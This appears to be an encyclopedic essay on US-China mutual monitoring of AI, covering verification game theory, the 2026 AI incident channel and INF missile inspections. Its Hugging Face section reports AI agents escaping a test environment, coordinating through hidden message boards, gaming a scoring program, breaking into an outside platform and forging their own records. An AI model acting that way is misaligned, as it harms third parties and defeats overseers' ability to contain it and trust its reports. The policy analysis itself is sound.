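# Mutual Monitoring of AI Development by the United States and China, and the Problem of Rewarding Monitors

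## Why rivals would let each other look, and how a monitor can fail

Mutual monitoring of AI development is an arrangement in which the United States and China each gather information about the AI systems the other is building, at least partly with the other's consent. The two countries build the world's most advanced AI, and each government sees it as central to their rivalry. Monitoring would mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, which companies train in very large data centres. Little monitoring exists yet. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, but the agreement gives neither side a right to inspect anything. Rivals have far more experience monitoring weapons, and they found ways to check on each other even when they expected cheating. There is also a body of theory about when checking works.

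### Monitoring, verification and national technical means

Monitoring means gathering information about what another party is doing, with or without its consent. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping to an agreed rule. The distinction follows *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC. A monitor is whoever gathers the information, whether a state, an international inspector, an auditor, a company, or an insider who reports what they have seen.

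Monitoring differs from verification because even a perfect photograph doesn't establish whether the rule permits what it shows. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, describes a sequence in which negotiators write the limits, monitoring systems collect data, analysts interpret the data, political leaders decide whether the findings amount to a violation, and the government responds. The leaders' decision is a political judgement because the data almost always leave some doubt. In the case of AI, a monitor might report that a data centre drew an unusual amount of power in March, and somebody would have to decide whether the cause was a forbidden training run or heavy use of a chatbot.

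National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites, radar and signals interception. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that the phrase is also a euphemism for anything an intelligence service can find out. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observed that American and Soviet treaties defined far more obscure items in meticulous detail but never defined this one, and that neither side pressed for a definition. Under the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, each side nevertheless promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. A draft treaty for AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows the wording. Making this promise to an adversary that is photographing its territory makes sense for a state only if it gains something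 from being seen.

### What both sides stand to lose

Some dangers from AI cross borders. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists models that help attackers break into computer networks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and unreliable models whose mistakes could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. A criminal group can use a Chinese model to attack American hospitals or an American model to attack Chinese ones. Neither government gains from such attacks, or from a laboratory in the other country losing control of a system.

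Both countries can also lose by not knowing what precautions the other takes. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume that it is sacrificing safety to win. A government that believes this has a reason to sacrifice safety too. If that belief is false, both countries take an unnecessary risk.

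Neither country will hold back without being able to see whether the other is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, argues that a state may refuse to restrain itself under a treaty if it can't trust others to do so, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, argues that governments might also refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing something similar.

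Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead, in which each country improves its own safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and warn against running the new dialogue as if it were arms control. That seems right for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as testing a model for weapons-related skills before release. But it doesn't address measures that would set a country back in the race, such as delaying a large training run or capping its size. Whether each side takes those measures depends on what it can see the other doing.

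### A two-state game

A small game shows how much a state needs to see. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race, and each cell gives the row state's payoff first. The payoffs are illustrative, and the argument depends on their order.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a country a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

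Suppose the two states agree to hold back and watch each other. If one cheats, there is a chance q that its rival detects the cheating and goes back to racing, which leaves both with 1. Otherwise the cheating goes undetected and the cheater gets 4. Cheating is therefore worth 4(1−q) + q, or 4−3q, on average. Honest restraint is worth 3, so it is the better choice once q exceeds 1/3.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more elaborate model, in which a leading and a following AI power agree to pause frontier development. Its payoffs, built from assumed values for survival, strategic control and cost, are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. With these payoffs, a detection chance of about 32 percent removes the temptation to cheat, which is close to the one in three from the simpler game. In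 both games, this threshold equals the extra gain from cheating successfully, divided by the difference between the payoffs for cheating successfully and getting caught.

Gan also points out that at the 32 percent detection threshold, a state that cheats anyway goes undetected 68 percent of the time. The threshold discourages a government that calculates the odds correctly, but one that miscalculates, or cares less about the consequences, will probably cheat undetected. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium of the monitored game, so good monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

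The threat to go back to racing deters cheating only if the betrayed state would prefer racing to staying behind. In the illustration it does, because racing is worth 1 to it and staying behind is worth 0. Gan also tries a version in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. There the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating at that point. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A more dangerous race therefore gives both states more reason to want the agreement, but it can also weaken the punishment that enforces it.

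Monitors also make mistakes, but Gan's model assumes that every finding is true. Let f be the chance of a false alarm, a report of a violation when both states have complied, and suppose that a false alarm ends restraint just as a true one does. Honest restraint is then worth 3(1−f) + f, or 3−2f. This exceeds the value of cheating, 4−3q, only if q is greater than (1+2f)/3. If f is 0.2, the monitor has to catch real cheating with a chance above 0.47 instead of 0.33. A monitor that is as likely to accuse a compliant state as a cheating one cannot meet this condition, so it does not deter cheating.

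Being watched also exposes a state's secrets. Suppose this lowers each state's payoff by L. Cheating and honest states both lose L, so it doesn't affect the choice between cheating and complying, but it does affect the earlier choice of whether to take part. An honest participant gets 3−2f−L, while a state that stays out gets 1, the payoff from an open race. Honest states therefore take part only if L is below 2−2f. If f is 0.2, L must be below 1.6, compared with 2 when the monitor never errs.

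Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would object to the table itself. They argue that winning a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task, would be so dangerous, through war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy at home, that a state would rather hold back as long as its rival did too. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is holding back is above one in nine, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

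The crux is whether the leaders of either country see the race that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a United States that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent risk that China builds one if America refrains. A government that cares above all about its own survival would then go ahead. If monitoring brought the risk of China building one below 10 percent, the same government would hold back. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case, and an arrangement that works there will also work in the trust dilemma.

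### The transparency-security trade-off

The game treats q and L as separate numbers, but in practice the access that raises one usually raises the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, and a deal to avoid it could leave both sides better off, yet states arm almost everywhere and almost always. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can make its compliance visible by giving the other side access.

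In their model one state may arm and the other may watch. The arming state chooses to stay closed, which leaves the watcher with its own intelligence, or to open up. A secret programme succeeds in any given period with probability λ, and if it fails the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. Cheating therefore comes to light with probability λ + τ(1−λ), either because the new weapon exists and the cheat reveals it for leverage, or because the watcher spots the work in progress. Two requirements follow:

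- Transparency: τ must be high enough that cheating isn't worth trying.
- Security: the access must not teach the watcher so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming against the weaknesses it has seen, than keep the deal.

If the watcher needs more openness than the watched state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would like one. Coe and Vaynman also prove that when opening up reveals nothing except compliance, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the watched state can open up further until cheating is hopeless. On this account, distrust prevents arms control only when states have no safe way to relieve it.

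The two-state game illustrates how much false alarms reduce the exposure a state can accept. If exposure rises in proportion to detection and there are no false alarms, a state can accept losing secrets worth up to 0.6 for every ten percentage points of detection. When the false-alarm rate f is 0.2, that limit falls to 0.34, because the state needs more detection and has a smaller gain to offset the lost secrets.

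Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from the years between the world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. The warship limits included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one from spies or the press. Land and air forces were harder to monitor, because reservists look like civilians and a factory that makes airliners can make bombers. France wanted inspections before it would accept limits on them. Britain refused inspections, in part because its stocks of war material had run so low that it relied on keeping the shortage secret. One minister spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard", and the government worried especially that France would discover how little a British guarantee against Germany was worth. The United States feared what Japan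 might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

Some scholars explain such failures mainly by domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. The British papers fit this explanation well, but it is less certain to hold everywhere because Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases.

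The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and what is near it. Large, slow, distinctive objects are easy to watch from outside, while small, quick or ambiguous ones require close inspection, which reveals far more at a military base than at a power station. A big AI data centre is easy to see from outside, but the work inside it, like the work in an aircraft factory, requires close inspection.

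Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They think a superintelligence project is a better candidate, since it would need the very largest data centres and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. They suggest that states keep such training clusters separate from computers that serve the military. There is reason to doubt this separation, because in Gan's description of a frontier laboratory the same chips serve customers, train stronger models and run safety research. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run may therefore see much of the laboratory's other work. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

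Monitoring can expose companies' secrets as well as military ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. Even cooperation on safety can reveal sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of tests for whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which involve information that governments guard closely.

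Negotiators have found ways to ease the trade-off. Under what UNIDIR and VERTIC call managed access, the host may cover equipment that the treaty doesn't cover with shrouds, switch off certain computers, or admit inspectors only to randomly chosen areas. Each lowers L without reducing q much. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new technical tools could do the same for AI and make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. If that holds up, much of Coe and Vaynman's pessimism would no longer apply to AI.

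### Detection in time

The q in the game is the chance of detecting a violation while there is still time to respond. A violation discovered after the cheater has won counts as a miss. Similarly, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service, when it is confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can meet this standard even if small violations are missed or discovered late. Limits on battleships met it easily, because a navy that learned a rival had started a new ship had years to start building its own.

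AI may allow much less time, and Gan gives a reason why the time would shrink. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind, and both countries stop improving their systems but keep installing chips. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, because it has more computing power to close the same gap. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible lead hasn't changed.

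The same point holds for detection rates. At the start of Gan's pause, monitoring that would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme gives the necessary 32 percent chance of finding it within the 12-month window. If monitoring stays at that level for two years, the chance of finding a new programme in time falls to about 17 percent as the window shrinks. More monitoring could make up for this, but after month 19 in Gan's example it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The shrinking of the window is more robust. It occurs in all of Gan's variations that have a window to begin with, and countries closer in computing power start with a shorter one.

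Violators will also try to delay detection. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent that might spend billions of dollars on a covert AI project and billions more on defeating the checks. A detection rate measured on careless violators is a poor guide to the chance of catching such an opponent.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an agreement depends on how far breaking it raises the defector's chance of winning the race. Early detection keeps the defector's head start small, which makes cheating less tempting. Quick monitoring therefore both raises q and lowers the payoff of 4 that a cheater hopes for.

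### Four ways a monitor can fail

Real monitors have interests of their own, unlike the monitor described so far, which had only fixed rates of detection and error. This matters most for a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state has complied, which looks like the neatest way to escape the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman think this would work in principle, but only if both sides trust the third party to be able and willing to do its duty. Any monitor, neutral or national, can fall short in four ways.

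A monitor can fail to search, because searching takes effort and a report of "nothing found" looks the same either way. It can invent or exaggerate violations, as a state might when it demands a special inspection to discredit a rival. It can collude with the party it monitors, keeping quiet about what it finds in return for money, favours or an easy relationship. It can also use its access for other purposes, such as gathering military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

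In the game, idleness and collusion lower q, inventing violations raises f, and misusing access raises L. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that states could request special inspections maliciously or use them to fish for unrelated information, but reported in 2003 that states had seldom used them and had not abused them. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it is limited evidence because the inspections were rarely used. Some treaties try to discourage abuse by making a state pay for an unjustified inspection it demanded, which also makes an honest state hesitate when it is unsure of its suspicion. Rewarding monitors for each violation they catch has the opposite problem, because it gives idle monitors a reason to search but also gives dishonest ones a reason to invent violations.

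## The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It is the closest thing the two governments have to monitoring each other's AI by consent, but it is very weak because each government monitors and reports on its own country's models.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, but Asia Society doubts that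 either side brought enough technical capacity. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

Later that year, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump replaced Biden, and the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years.

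Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. The talks began after about eighteen weeks.

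Those first talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade consultations between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Two weeks earlier, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported an American idea for laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. In New York, Bessent instead proposed an alert system between governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave AI one sentence and no details in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

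Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced an agreement between the United States and China to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House announcement, which called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported the dialogue and the channel, but used the term "AI". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

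On 3 October, a week after the announcement, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. Officials had apparently not yet settled how to use the channel when the presidents agreed that it should exist.

Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

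Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI agreement that Bessent announced the next day concerned weapons, not incidents. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives two versions of it from the same interview: that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version would let a machine launch a minor strike alone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

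The Shenzhen statement goes further than the Lima one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had argued in May that the two countries should add detailed procedures and agreed red lines to the Lima understanding. They have published neither. Satellites can't show whether an officer or a program approved a strike, so for now each side has to rely on what the other says.

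It's unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and no English-language report of it taking place seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' meeting as the round. Any results from a separate round are not public. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

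### What the two governments have left open

In outline, each government tells the other if a model from its own country causes a serious incident. According to EconoTimes, the public statements don't say what counts as a reportable incident, who staffs the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The statements also don't provide for anyone to check whether a report is true or complete.

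The threshold for reporting matters because incidents are common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of cases of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often over many steps.) If governments reported every such case, the important ones would be easy to miss, but if they reported only catastrophes, the reports would come too late to be much use.

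The channel is hard to staff because the people in both countries who understand the models mostly lack the power to act. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap. The US government's main body for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. Bessent has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has only a small staff for the task and has not traditionally had a major role in AI. China divides the work among many ministries and has no evaluator with clear authority.

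The missing follow-up could be dangerous in a crisis. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

In the two-state game, L was what a state loses by being watched, and q was the chance that its rival catches it cheating. A government that reports on itself chooses what to reveal, so L is close to zero, which probably explains why the two presidents could agree to the channel so easily. But a government can also choose not to report its own cheating, so the channel adds little to q. Neither country has promised to limit its AI development, so there are also no violations to detect.

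A channel like this can still work well when a government has its own reasons to report honestly. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally shut down an American hospital network, Beijing would want Washington to know quickly that nobody had ordered it, and a trusted contact could prevent retaliation.

### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to mislead

In most other cases the two pull apart. Let D be what a government loses by admitting an incident and B what it gains by reporting, such as help or goodwill. Let p be the chance that the other side would find out anyway, and S the extra damage from being caught hiding it. Reporting costs D − B. Silence costs p(D + S) on average. A government that weighs only these costs will report if

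D − B < p(D + S).

If reporting brings no gain and S is half of D, the government reports only when the chance of discovery is above two thirds. If B is also half of D, the threshold falls to one third. These numbers are only illustrative, but governments will tend to report incidents that their rival was likely to discover anyway and keep quiet about those that never left a laboratory's own network. Self-reporting therefore works best where each side already has other ways of finding out about incidents.

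D includes embarrassment and legal exposure. State attorneys general in the United States opened investigations into OpenAI after its agents broke into another company, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A full account of an incident can also reveal how capable an unreleased model is and where its developer's defences are weak.

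Admitting an incident would also give the rival country an argument. In a post before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked whether Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to disclose risks. An American report of a serious incident would strengthen that case, while a Chinese report would help the American officials who want sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

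A government might also use the channel to mislead. Most worryingly, a state that had deliberately attacked its rival's networks could report that an AI agent had escaped. An honest government would send the same report after a real accident, and the recipient couldn't tell the two apart without an independent check. A government could also exaggerate a danger to try to get its rival to slow down, or report only incidents at companies it already disliked.

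Both sides have grounds for suspecting commercial motives. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes how China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and how the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Some of these concerns may be justified, but a company that loses customers to a security warning will suspect the motive behind it, and so will its government. The CCTV post asked the two countries to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the Center for American Progress wanted them to start by agreeing on how to define that distinction.

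### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026, two months before the presidents agreed on the channel, shows what the channel might have added. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to close off from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

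METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

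Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, put together the earlier history from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) gives the date on which OpenAI named itself. With METR's dates added, the sequence looks like this:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Beijing could learn from public sources |
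|---|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training begin to leave one another messages on an internal OpenAI system | Nothing |
| 4 July | Their activity causes an outage; OpenAI deletes the messages | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | Agents in a new test set up another message board and attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| Week before 21 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | That someone had broken in |
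| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it | Who was responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives its conference talk | That the trouble began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The scale, the organisation and the likely motive |

Before 21 July, Beijing could have learned who was responsible only from OpenAI, from someone OpenAI had told, or by spying. The US government may not have been able to help. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the FBI declined to comment, and in September the Center for American Progress still could not say whether federal authorities were investigating. The channel connects two governments, but a company will usually be the first to know of an incident. Bessent told the news outlet Axios, as Brown reported, that the US government's reviews of new models are voluntary,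 so Washington may also have to wait for a company to come forward.

OpenAI itself didn't know at first that the attackers were its own agents. Willison recounts that it found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. Until then, even a completely honest company would have had nothing to report about the attack.

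Had the channel existed, it probably would not have required a report on 4 July, when OpenAI had an outage on its own systems and there was no known victim outside the company. The incentive to report was also weak then, because the chance of discovery was low. It is less clear whether the break-in itself would have required a report. Stan describes the American proposal as covering incidents that count as national security threats, and Hugging Face is an American company, so an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could have decided that the break-in did not qualify.

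There is a good argument on the other side. Hundreds of agents had acted against their developer's intentions and reached the open internet, where a Chinese server could have been the next target. OpenAI's agents crossed borders in other cases. Chen mentions a September Reuters report that they had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June. Beijing would surely have wanted to hear about such behaviour in July. Nothing the two governments have published settles which view is right.

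An early report might also have been wrong. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder repeated the company's account that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. A month later, METR concluded that they had done so mostly to learn how the test was scored. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but it does to a Chinese laboratory trying to work out whether its own agents might do the same.

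METR's work also shows how much an outside monitor can depend on the company it examines. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the trouble in May, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

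METR also said it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgements about wording and redaction, though it stands by its findings. This is a mild and unusually candid case of a monitor protecting its relationship with the party it monitors. The evidence was also flawed, because the agents had studied how to forge their own records and about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained small forgeries. An inspector from a rival country would face all these difficulties with far less cooperation.

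Even so, by the end of August, more information about the break-in was publicly available in Beijing than any published rule of the channel would require Washington to send. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to go further and open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident, with time for Chinese questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing China what American researchers are observing is a powerful way to influence the country. Bessent told Axios that the talks covered uncontrolled agents, but public accounts don't mention a briefing.

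### Doubts, and a smaller aim

Many Chinese commentators distrust Washington's reasons for the talks. Asia Times (2026) describes a view in state media that Washington wanted them because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that it would tighten controls on Chinese AI whatever was said. US policy gives this view some support. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, although Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had urged both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting, but only if they are reciprocal. In remarks translated by aisafetychina, she said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone.

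American doubts are more often about whether the talks can produce anything. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even that. Asia Society thinks the obstacle is partly bureaucratic. It says the Geneva talks didn't last because leaders endorsed them without assigning capable agencies to continue them, which produced "a channel rather than a process". It expects the next attempt to take at least a year or two. The slow start since May fits that explanation, although distrust would also have slowed progress.

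Others expect or propose a more modest start. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Chen that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to focus on defining basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

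The smaller aim of shared awareness seems right for now. It doesn't require either government to believe everything the other reports, because each can compare an alert with what companies, victims and journalists have published. The channel could add speed, which would have been most valuable in the days when Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who. If the victim had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would have spent those days wondering whether the United States was responsible. An American official with a known number to call could at least have told them that Washington had not ordered the attack and was trying to find out who had, although Beijing could not have confirmed this.

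## American and Soviet inspections of each other's missiles

From July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other country, where they could check what came out, day and night, for almost 13 years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, allowed these inspections. It banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II.

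### How both sides came to accept inspectors

Relations were poor for most of the negotiations. The talks began in 1981, but the Soviets walked out in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Secretary of State George Shultz flew to Moscow in April 1987 even though the US Senate had urged him not to go because of a spy scandal at the American embassy. The scandal turned out to be based on false confessions.

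In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place". Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting, and that Gorbachev then offered Shultz even more. This response alarmed officials in Washington. Time magazine reported that some hardliners had wanted strict demands because they expected Moscow to refuse, while the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies opposed the demands because they feared Moscow would agree. An agreement would have given the Soviets the same right to enter American missile factories. In August the Americans asked for far fewer inspections.

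Because inspections would be reciprocal, the Americans had to work out how much inspection they could accept themselves, whether or not the Soviet offers were sincere. Maynard Glitman, who led the American negotiators, described the difficulty in an oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' memories. A colleague called it the "Fruit Loops problem", because the American draft would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a breakfast cereal factory. Glitman thought the Soviets made some of their offers for propaganda and would not have carried them out, whereas the National Security Archive treats them as sincere.

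The United States could accept less verification partly because Gorbachev had agreed in July to abolish the missiles instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that American officials said a total ban would be much simpler to check. Once the deadline for destroying the missiles has passed, finding one is enough to prove a violation of a ban, while an inspector checking a limit also has to know how many others exist.

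### From exchanged lists to the factory gate

The two governments first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and site that the treaty covered, with dimensions, photographs and coordinates. The Soviet Union declared about 130 sites and the United States 31. Inspectors then checked the lists and later changes to them through five kinds of inspection, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*, part of an official history.

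| Inspection | When | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Counted everything at the declared sites and compared it with the lists |
| Elimination | 1988–1991 | Watched and recorded the destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Closeout | After a site shut down | Confirmed that banned activity there had stopped |
| Short-notice | 1988–2001, up to 185 for each side | Searched a current or former missile site of their choice |
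| Portal monitoring | 1988–2001, continuously | Checked vehicles leaving one plant in each country |

For a short-notice inspection, a team of ten landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, the host had nine hours to get them there. The team normally had up to 24 hours to search the site.

Neither side could destroy a missile unless the other's inspectors were watching. The Soviets blew up many of theirs and destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them, while the Americans burned out the Pershings' engines and crushed the casings. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Over the full 13 years, the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Americans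 had many more sites to visit and more missiles to watch being destroyed.

The plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, posed the hardest problem for inspectors. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters, so the plant could have shipped SS-20s disguised as SS-25s. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 Americans watched the gate and patrolled the fence without entering the plant. They weighed and measured vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, and eight times a year they could choose a canister and look inside. They could tell the missiles apart because the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

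Suppose that 40 missiles left the plant in a year and five were SS-20s in disguise. Inspectors who opened eight at random would find at least one of the five about 69 percent of the time. If only one missile were in disguise, they would find it 20 percent of the time. In the two-state game, cheating was not worthwhile if the chance of detection was above one in three. By that standard, and with these invented numbers, the eight openings alone would deter a production programme but not the smuggling of a single missile, though one missile would hardly have changed the military balance.

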